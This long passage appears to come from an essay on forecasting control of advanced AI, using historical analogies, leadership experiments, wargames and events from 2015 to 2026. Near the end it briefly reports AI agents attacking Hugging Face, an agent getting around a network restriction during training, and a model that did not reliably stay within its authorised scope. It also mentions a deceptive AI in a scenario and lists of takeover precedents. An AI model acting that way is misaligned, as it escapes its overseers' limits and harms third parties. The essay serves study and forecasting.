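Historians have questioned this scene. A biography of Julianus on Perseids, a digital library of classical texts, reports that the nineteenth-century scholar Niebuhr could not believe in a literal auction. According to the biography, though, hardly any ancient event has better evidence. But Dio was not in the camp, had often opposed Julianus in court, and wrote under the dynasty that replaced him. In another ancient account, ToposText's *Scriptores Historia Augusta, Didius Julianus*, Julianus goes to the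 senate first. The expectation that new emperors would pay the guards matters more to a forecaster than whether there was a literal auction. *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire* (Johns, 2026) traces such payments back to Claudius in AD 41.

Given that custom, an observer could have predicted that an emperor who paid less and demanded more discipline would be in danger. She could also have predicted that generals on the frontiers would not accept the guards' choice. Septimius Severus, a contestant who commanded three legions on the Danube, correctly forecast that he would have to fight the governors of Syria and Britain once Julianus was gone. He gave the nearer one the title of Caesar to keep him from fighting, and marched on Rome.

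She would probably not have predicted what happened on the day Pertinax died. Dio thinks Pertinax could have had his attackers killed, since he had cavalry and a night watch at hand. Instead he walked out to talk to them. Most of them looked at the ground and sheathed their swords, but then one man struck him. The guards' collapse is even harder to reconcile with their reputation. They had grown soft, and Dio and his fellow senators laughed at their preparations. When Severus wrote that he would spare them if they handed over Pertinax's murderers, they did so. The senate condemned Julianus, and he died after 66 days as emperor.

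The guardianship dilemma persisted even when the guards changed. Severus dismissed the whole guard and rebuilt it with soldiers from his own legions, but Weapons and Warfare notes that the new guard went on toppling emperors. A company that responds to a scandal by replacing everyone who can change its AI system might face the same problem a few years later, because the new people in those jobs could change the system too.

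This comparison fits the people around an AI system better than the system itself. The guards sold the throne because they wanted money and feared revenge, and a group of engineers might have the same motives. Nobody knows whether an AI system would want anything a bidder could offer.

### The soldiers who kept Egypt

Mamluks were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, then converted, trained and freed. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought them in large numbers. Most of his free troops had deserted him in 1239, while his few dozen mamluks had stayed. A soldier who had no family in Egypt and owed his whole career to one master seemed the safest servant a ruler could have.

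Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade under King Louis IX was threatening Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid the death until his son Turanshah could arrive. In the meantime the mamluks crushed the French vanguard at Mansura, and in April they helped capture Louis. Turanshah gave the best posts to companions he had brought with him. Chroniclers say he would get drunk, slash at candles with his sword and threaten to do the same to his father's mamluks. The mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250.

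Someone who knew the region's history could have seen the danger. Al-Salih owed his throne to soldiers, some of them mamluks, who had deposed his brother. In 861, Turkish soldiers of the same kind had murdered a caliph in Iraq who was trying to weaken them. The clearest warning was that the mamluks were loyal to the man who had raised them, and he could not pass that loyalty on to his son.

But the killers proclaimed Shajar al-Durr as ruler, which was almost unheard of for a woman. An observer reasoning from those earlier cases would have expected them to choose a more generous member of the same family. When princes in Syria refused to accept Shajar al-Durr, she married a mamluk commander, Aybak, and he took the throne. For a few years he kept a child of the old dynasty beside him for appearances. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517 and kept up their numbers mainly by buying more boys. The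 murder also surprised the French. Louis had just agreed a ransom with Turanshah and had to renegotiate it with his killers.

The case raises the question of what an AI system trained to follow a named leader will do when she dies or loses her job. It also suggests that agreements with that leader may lapse. The comparison is weakest on remedies. Turanshah could not change how his father's soldiers felt about him, but a new chief executive with access to the system could retrain or delete it if it did not resist. The mamluks were also ambitious men who risked losing their careers, whereas an AI system might not care about losing its post.

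### The company that became a government

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. When it attacked the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine to resume trading. It built up a serious army only in the 1740s, to fight French rivals in southern India, and by then the empire was breaking up.

In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the enemy's generals, Mir Jafar, to hold back his troops, and rewarded him with the throne. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

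The contestants included the Company's directors in London, their employees in India, British ministers and Indian rulers. The directors had little control, because sending a letter to Bengal and getting an answer took about a year. An employee could start a war, win it and report it before the directors could forbid it. The directors faced much the same problem as Aguirre's slow chief executive, except that many of their employees were also enriching themselves.

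When the East India Company ran short of money in 1772, ministers got their chance to gain more control over it. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to regulate it, then set up a government board to supervise it in 1784. Later laws ended its monopoly on trade with India and, in 1833, stopped it from trading at all, so its only remaining business was governing. Much of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, and the following year Parliament transferred its powers and armies to the Crown.

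In January 1759 Clive wrote to the minister William Pitt that so large a territory might be too much for a trading company, and suggested that the state take it over. The state did so 99 years later, so a forecasting question with a deadline of 1770, or even 1850, would have resolved "no". Forecasters who expect governments to take over AI companies could also be right about the outcome but expect it too soon, since supervision can tighten for a very long time before a government removes the owners.

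The Indian mutiny of 1857 was a shock despite smaller ones at Vellore in 1806 and Barrackpore in 1824. Some officers vouched for their regiments until the men turned on them. After the Crown took over the East India Company's forces, the Company's European soldiers also protested because nobody had asked them if they wanted to change employers, and about 10,000 of them left the service.

The East India Company's closest counterpart is a frontier developer, not the developer's AI system. The Company's history suggests watching for times when a developer needs something from the state, such as a loan, because ministers can then set conditions. But the Company conquered territory that was months of travel from Parliament, while an American developer is within reach of American courts and police. The Company also had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years or so, and AI developers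 have no such charter.

### Selection

These four cases are famous because somebody lost control. People write fewer books about guards who stood at the door for thirty years and then retired. Each case has a less dramatic relative:

| Case | Related case that went differently | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear custody | In 1960 the US Army's leading rocket team moved to NASA, a civilian agency | The army had no urgent use for space rockets |
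| Praetorian Guard | The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506 and has never chosen one | The guard is small, and cardinals hold the election |
| Mamluks | Ottoman janissaries murdered Sultan Osman II in 1622 but left his family on the throne | Few people would have accepted a ruler from outside the dynasty |
| East India Company | The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its vast territory to Canada in 1870 | It had no large army and received £300,000 |

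Selective coverage by historians can make rebellion look much more common than it was. Suppose that 10 of 100 palace guards overthrew their rulers, and that historians cover nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that stayed loyal. Someone who read every account would think that half of all guards rebelled, when the true figure is one in ten.

Even the Praetorian Guard obeyed Rome's emperors most of the time. From its founding around 27 BC until the death of Pertinax in AD 193, its members or commanders helped to kill between three and five emperors, depending on how one counts palace plots. That is at most about one killing per fifty years, or 2 per cent a year. But Rome had only nineteen emperors in that period, so an emperor's chance of dying this way was between 16 and 26 per cent. The annual rate is useful for forecasting the next year, and the rate per emperor is useful for forecasting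 how a leader's career will end.

Selection can also hide failures of control. If a company's staff quietly stopped following its directors' instructions and profits rose, the directors might never find out, and no historian would record it.

### Lists of precedents for superintelligence

Writers who warn about superintelligence have published lists of precedents to show that their fears have a basis in history. One list matches earlier disasters to thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of a stronger party taking control include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, rats on oceanic islands, the East India Company and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023.

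A more focused essay draws on three European conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, each with a tiny force by local standards. The essay responds to the view that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. It argues that the invaders had only moderately better technology and won mainly because their greater practice at conquest had made them better at strategy and diplomacy. It also suggests imagining people with AI advisers defeating people without them, which would make the precedent relevant to a contest between humans.

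Critics objected most strongly that the essay neglected disease. Smallpox and other European infections killed a large share of the Native Americans whom the Spanish conquered. The author replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. The author also limited the conclusion to times of chaos at first, but later removed that limit after reading three histories. A critic responded that Albuquerque had mostly captured trading ports, a much smaller achievement than conquering a civilisation. Others argued that the technological gap was wider than the essay allowed, since the Aztecs and Incas had never faced cavalry and nobody around the Indian Ocean had ships like Portugal's.

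Historians generally attribute the Spanish conquests to several causes combined. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a university textbook, lists the conquerors' audacity, their firearms and horses, and divisions within both empires. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush while an Inca army of about 40,000 was nearby, and he took Cuzco with help from local allies.

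The conquests refute the claim that a small force can never defeat a much larger society. They are very weak evidence of how often this happens, because the essay started from spectacular successes. Japan in the 1850s also faced foreigners with far better weapons, and it modernised without losing its independence. A longer list doesn't solve this problem, since a determined author can find thirteen precedents for almost anything. An AI system helped extensively with the list of thirteen, and such help makes precedents even faster to collect.

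### Setting the weight

Suppose Congress puts a powerful AI system under a civilian agency, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the armed forces will be running their own copy within ten years. The forecaster starts at 20 per cent, based on civilian agencies in general. The nuclear case points to about 90 per cent, because the military received its first nuclear components less than five years after the law putting nuclear weapons under civilian control was signed.

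She then checks the features. The armed forces want immediate access, and the president can order a transfer alone, as in 1946. But the agency has its own technicians, and there is no war. A civilian agency can also gain staff from the military instead of losing equipment to it, as NASA did. She gives the analogy a weight of 0.2, so her estimate becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90, or 34 per cent. With a weight of 0.4 it would have been 48 per cent. She can't calculate the right weight, so she should write down her reasons for choosing it and report how much the estimate depends on it.

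Several analogies may provide less evidence than they seem to. In both the Praetorian and mamluk cases, armed guards turned on a new ruler who threatened their privileges, so a forecaster who gave each case full weight would largely be counting the same lesson twice.

A forecaster should give a historical analogy more weight when the present case gains a feature of the historical one that it had lacked. If a civilian agency fell behind and borrowed 500 officers to run its data centre, she would have good reason to raise the weight, even if the president had just promised that the AI system would stay in civilian hands.

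## Using experiments and role-play exercises

Pertinax might have survived his guards if he had boasted less, or they might have killed any emperor who inherited an empty treasury. Nobody can rerun AD 193 with a different emperor, but researchers can put different people in the same position in a laboratory, or give some of them more power, and see what changes. Most forecasts about control of AI involve choosing how much to rely on what is known about a person and how much on the position that person holds, and the results of these experiments bear on that choice.

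### Leaders who divide money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested whether power corrupts. For their first experiment, they randomly picked 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to share money with followers in the same room, who had no say.

By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's share, or take 50 more at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more and took away 180. Others had three followers instead of one. This is how often leaders chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense:

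| Followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

The effect is large, but power may not explain all of it. The fourth option tripled what a leader could take. Three followers also shared the same total loss, so each lost only a third as much, and Bendahan and colleagues accept that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each follower. Which explanation is right may not matter much for a forecast about AI, because an executive with sole access to a powerful system would have more options, more to gain and a very large number of people to spread the harm across.

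In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each and earned $59 on average. Beforehand, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. The researchers then gave 72 of the leaders two extra followers after the fifth decision and the more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47 per cent of those with little power avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. So even without extra power, more than half broke their own stated standard at least once.

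Students who scored higher on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes a later experiment that linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. This supports the Swiss result but does not repeat the same experiment. Some caution is sensible, because a well-known claim that "power poses" change people's hormones and appetite for risk failed when other researchers tested it on a larger group in 2015.

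The experiments leave out much of what restrains real leaders. The students were about 21 years old, they could not be caught, and their followers could not refuse to cooperate. They were also made leaders at random, whereas real leaders have usually spent years seeking the job. If ambitious people are already more selfish, the experiments would understate how selfishly powerful people behave. The experiments are good evidence that a forecaster should expect worse conduct when someone gains unchecked discretion, but they don't show how much worse to expect.

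### What happens when a leader dies

Researchers cannot assign national leaders at random, but they can study what happens when a leader dies unexpectedly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared economic growth in the five years before and after 57 leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. These deaths are a better test than election defeats because a recession can cause a leader to lose an election but is much less likely to cause a heart attack.

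Growth rates changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. If σ is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth, T the number of years on each side of the death, and J the variation around deaths divided by the variation expected by chance, the effect of a leader is

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

With σ at 6 percentage points, T at 5 and J at 1.312, θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation above average (better than roughly five in six leaders) therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is independent of the successor's.

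For autocrats, J was 1.621, which gives an effect of 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. That may be because institutions restrain democratic leaders, but the test would also show no effect if each leader resembled the last. They also found no effect on wars, although wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed an effect.

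Jones and Olken did not find that growth improved most after the deaths of the rulers who had governed longest, as one would expect if rulers got worse over time. This is some evidence against the idea that power steadily corrupts, though a ruler can abuse power without slowing the economy.

Assassination attempts allow a similar comparison, because luck often decides whether they succeed. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. Of the 298 attempts, 59 succeeded, according to Reason's *Kill Joy*. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt failed. Who rules can therefore affect a country's institutions as well as its economy.

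It is much harder to say which leaders make a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Economists with decades of data can seldom tell a good leader from a lucky one, so a forecaster who has only read profiles of a chief executive should not be very confident about how much difference she will make.

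A forecaster can reasonably start with how people in that post usually behave, then adjust for the individual's character, making a larger adjustment if she has more discretion. For example, the question might be whether the head of an AI company will exempt herself from the logging of staff use within a year, when a fifth of executives in comparable posts have done so. Evidence that she is scrupulous might lower the estimate from 20 to 17 per cent if auditors must approve any exemption, or to 12 per cent if she can decide alone. A founder who controls most of the votes is more like an autocrat without a legislature, so her character deserves more weight than that of a chief executive whom the board can dismiss.

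### Playing companies and governments

Role-play exercises try to reproduce how several organisations react to one another in contests over advanced AI, which a money-sharing experiment does not do. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams usually play the United States, China and two large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

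Most games had 8 to 12 players. Each turn represents two years, in which a team can take up to two policy actions of any kind and decide which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others will do, and can keep those choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Research advances through four levels, the highest of which is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A team that reaches this level must roll dice to see whether its system is safe.

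Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report how often things happened in words, not counts:

| What the players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |
| States competed directly instead of through companies | A large minority of games |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | A few games |
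| At least one party secretly broke such an agreement | Usually |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| One side gained a decisive advantage before anyone built the most advanced AI | Not often |

The second row is striking because many players worried about AI safety in real life, and the facilitators explicitly offered them the choice to delay in almost all games. Some groups paused at an earlier stage, which often led to better results, but once a team was ready to deploy, it went ahead.

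Players also stole a great deal. The side with the best hackers often surprised the side with the best AI by copying that AI on the final turn. Teams that had spent the whole game on research then discovered that they had neglected security.

We can learn little from the game about struggles inside a company. Two or three people play all of Microsoft, so the board can't dismiss the chief executive and engineers can't resign. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that their resistance might be realistic or, given the history of the East India Company, might be a failure of imagination.

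### How the rules shape the results

Some findings from role-play exercises result partly from the rules of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments nearly always fell behind the companies, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, although actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

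The ending of a game probably also affects how people play, because a company that delays on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. In the repeated race that Abraham and colleagues modelled, restraint was harder to sustain when the end was near, and players in a game that lasts an afternoon always know the end is near. The stakes are also pretend. Players may attack more readily than ministers would, because nobody loses a city if the attack goes wrong. They may also make concessions more readily, because they give up nothing real.

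At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and most participants were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. They often played China as steadier and more careful about safety than the United States. This may show how Western players imagine China, and is weak evidence of how its leaders would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

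The record of the games is also thin. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They relied largely on memory for the rest, and people tend to remember dramatic games, such as those that involved nuclear war, better than uneventful ones.

The games are therefore not a sample of real companies' decisions. If a team had an independent chance p of delaying deployment in each of 43 games, the chance of never seeing a delay would be (1 − p)⁴³, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 6.7 per cent. This suggests an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the chance of a delay, but only for similar players under the same rules. Running another thousand games would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to real companies.

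Other exercises have similar limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In its exercise, someone also plays the AI systems, so the AI can have its own aims, but its moves can only be as clever as the human playing it. The scenario was also widely read, and later players who know it may act out its story of a race with China and a deceptive AI.

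Participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises play senior American officials who must advise the president during an AI crisis. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025, they respond to cyberattacks before they know who or what is behind them. The exercise is useful for finding out what officials would ask for and where they would disagree. Since all the participants play American officials, it cannot show how often rival states would cooperate.

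### Whether role-play predicts anything

The best evidence that role-play can help with forecasting comes from more ordinary disputes. The researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a labour dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked them to pick the parties' actual decision from a short list. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. People who relied on their own judgement did little better, and game theorists were right about a third of the time. When students played the parties and argued with one another, about 60 per cent of their decisions matched the real ones.

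Green and J. Scott Armstrong later asked people to think through each party's role without acting it out, and their accuracy hardly improved. Acting out the roles seems to matter because each side has to respond to demands it did not invent. So a forecaster who imagines being a threatened chief executive should probably have someone else play the board.

This success supports using role-play for a dispute that is already under way, with known parties and a short list of possible decisions. It gives much less support to games about superintelligence, whose designers must invent the technology, the crisis and most of the options. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, and Green and Armstrong advocated the method.

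Games about advanced AI are more useful for finding things to investigate. In Intelligence Rising, partnerships between the American government and AI companies often left the companies with the final say over deployment, while the state provided military protection. Who holds a system and who may use it are separate questions in such partnerships, as with custody of the atomic bomb. The attacks by the losing side also show where cooperation tends to break down. Players who were behind felt justified in attacking because nothing guaranteed their country's independence once the winner had deployed its system. This is the commitment problem again, and it suggests watching for talks about such guarantees as well as talks about safety.

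### Running an exercise for a forecast

An exercise is most useful to a forecaster if it compares two conditions. Suppose she wants to know whether inspections would help the United States and China keep an agreement to slow down. She could run 20 games with inspections and 20 without, keep everything else the same and randomly assign players to the two versions. If someone breaks the agreement in 16 of the games without inspections and 8 of the games with them, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28. With 10 games of each kind and the same percentages, the margin would be about 40, so the true difference could be close to zero.

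Before the first game, the forecaster should write down what counts as breaking the agreement and what she expects to happen. An observer who does not know her forecast should record every move, including the uneventful ones. Several facilitators should take turns, because a facilitator who thinks races end badly may unconsciously steer the games that way.

The players should include people who have done similar jobs, such as former officials and company directors, and some who know Chinese politics well. The organizer should not tell them that the exercise is about broken agreements. She can also pay them according to how well their own side does, as Bendahan and colleagues did with the leaders in their experiment. Players still won't feel responsible for a country, but being generous will cost them money. To keep them from acting as if nothing follows the last turn, she can end the game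 at a random point without warning.

She then has to decide how far the result should move her estimate. Suppose that before the games she put the chance of a real agreement failing without inspections at 30 per cent. In the games, agreements failed 16 times out of 20 without inspections and 8 times out of 20 with them, so inspections cut the odds of failure from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3, a factor of six. Applying that factor in full would lower her estimate for a real agreement with inspections to about 7 per cent. That would rely far too much on the games, since players have never had to hide a real data centre. If she gives the result a quarter of its strength, by dividing the odds by the fourth root of six, the estimate falls to about 21 per cent. She has to choose the quarter by judgement, as she does the weight she gives a historical analogy.

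When a team makes a surprising move in a role-play exercise, the forecaster should check separately whether it is feasible. If a team evades inspectors by training its AI in a friendly third country, for example, she should find out whether that country has enough chips and electricity, and how often states have hidden weapons work abroad. A feasible move belongs in her forecast even if only one team in 40 games thought of it.

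## Checking expectations against conduct around AI since 2015

Unlike players in a simulation, the people who run AI companies and governments have been competing for real stakes since 2015, so their conduct can test earlier expectations of how they would behave. The test is fair only if the expectation came first. Forethought explained in 2025 how a chief executive might capture an AI company, so the fit between its account and what happened at OpenAI in 2023 does not count as a successful prediction. Older texts can also get too much credit, because someone searching afterwards can pick whichever one fits.

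### The founders of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. They said its research would be free from financial obligations, which would help it focus on benefiting people.

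By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Emails released through Musk's later lawsuit show that he initially wanted control of the company, though he wrote that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, replied that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. He added that since they all feared the head of DeepMind might become an AI dictator, it made no sense to give one of themselves the same opportunity. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI and left its board in February 2018.

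Robert Powell's 2006 article on the commitment problem would have led a reader to expect the other founders to refuse Musk control of OpenAI. Once he controlled a company close to building an AI system more capable than its overseers, nothing would have bound him to give up that control. The refusal supports the article only weakly, since Powell was writing about wars and the other founders may simply have disliked the terms. The emails are also a selective record, because Musk and OpenAI each published the ones that helped their own side.

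OpenAI's expectation about itself proved wrong. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and after a restructuring in October 2025 the nonprofit held only about a quarter of the shares, though it still appointed the board.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and his claims about its founding mission went to trial in the spring of 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, nine advisory jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought these claims too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, described the verdict as the end of a $150 billion case, but in the autumn Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and a mediator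 was trying to settle the whole dispute. A separate suit ended in June. *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that a judge found Musk's company xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal its secrets.

Theories of power don't predict whether a plaintiff will miss a deadline, so there is no earlier expectation to score here. But a forecasting question on whether Musk would win his main claims in 2026 would have resolved "no" because he missed a deadline, regardless of who was right.

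### Five days in November 2023

At a conference in June 2023, Altman said nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

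Altman's statement that the board could dismiss him was correct, but anyone who relied on it would have misjudged who would be running the company a week after his dismissal. Selectorate theory, published in 2003, did better because it doesn't assume that the people a leader needs are the ones with formal authority. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the board could hardly promise them that the sale would go ahead without Altman.

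These events still support the theory only weakly, because nobody seems to have written down before November 2023 that Altman's winning coalition was his staff and Microsoft. If the employees had accepted his firing and gone back to work, observers could just as easily have said afterwards that the coalition was the board.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department started using Anthropic's AI model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. Six months later, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the company gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

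Forethought predicted in April 2025 that leaders would press for AI that obeyed them, so this expectation was clearly met. It was not very demanding, because armies have always wanted equipment that works on command, and the department asked for lawful uses, not loyalty to one person. Anthropic's refusal was more surprising. In the Forethought scenario described earlier, management overrules engineers who ask for extra ethical limits, whereas Anthropic's management kept two limits and faced consequences for it.

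Talks collapsed in February 2026. On 4 March the department sent Anthropic two notices, under different laws, designating it a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally keeps that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the decision cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. For a time after the talks failed, the military still relied on Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

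Two courts then reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In the majority's view, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that honest and open restrictions were not the kind of risk the law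 was meant to address.

Forethought hoped that government contracts would protect an AI system's refusals from officials. In this case, officials accepted a contract with limits, demanded after six months that the limits be removed, and blacklisted the supplier that refused. If the appeals court's reading stands, a company could lose military business for building in refusals of any kind, and future suppliers will know this when they negotiate.

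On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 4 December.

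Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Events will soon show whether he is right. Full-court rehearings are rare, so a forecaster would also want to know how many such rulings the court has let stand since 2018.

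Neither side has changed its position. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition, so the parties don't agree even on what the restrictions are.

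A bolder forecast about companies and governments remains unresolved. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, reasoning that it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. So far the government has stopped buying from a company that displeased it, but it has shown no sign of taking over an AI company.

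### Election spending

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally try to get regulation designed for their own benefit. His theory suggests that AI companies would spend heavily on politics once regulation threatened them, and they did. They also spent against each other, which his theory would have been less help in predicting.

Two networks of political funds did most of the direct spending on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei help to fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

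| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

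The money went mainly to a House primary in New York instead, where Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI law, was a candidate. He lost, with $8 million spent against him and $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future presumably hoped that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. It also angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. As in November 2023, though on a smaller scale, staff restrained an executive whose company still needed them.

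In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Some politicians disagreed with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

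### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work they could have continued. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

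Executives also asked for collective restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

On its strictest reading, the 2013 racing model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that if rivals are close and each regards a rival's victory as a disaster, none of them will give up any speed for safety. That prediction failed, because AI companies have given up some. But the companies may think a rival's victory would be less than a disaster, in which case the model would predict some caution.

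In May 2026 Tan made the more specific prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race unless governments changed the incentives. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, and OpenAI slowed down even though governments changed very little. But OpenAI restarted its largest run within six weeks of discovering the attack, and Tan was writing about states. The September pause is stronger evidence against his prediction, because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

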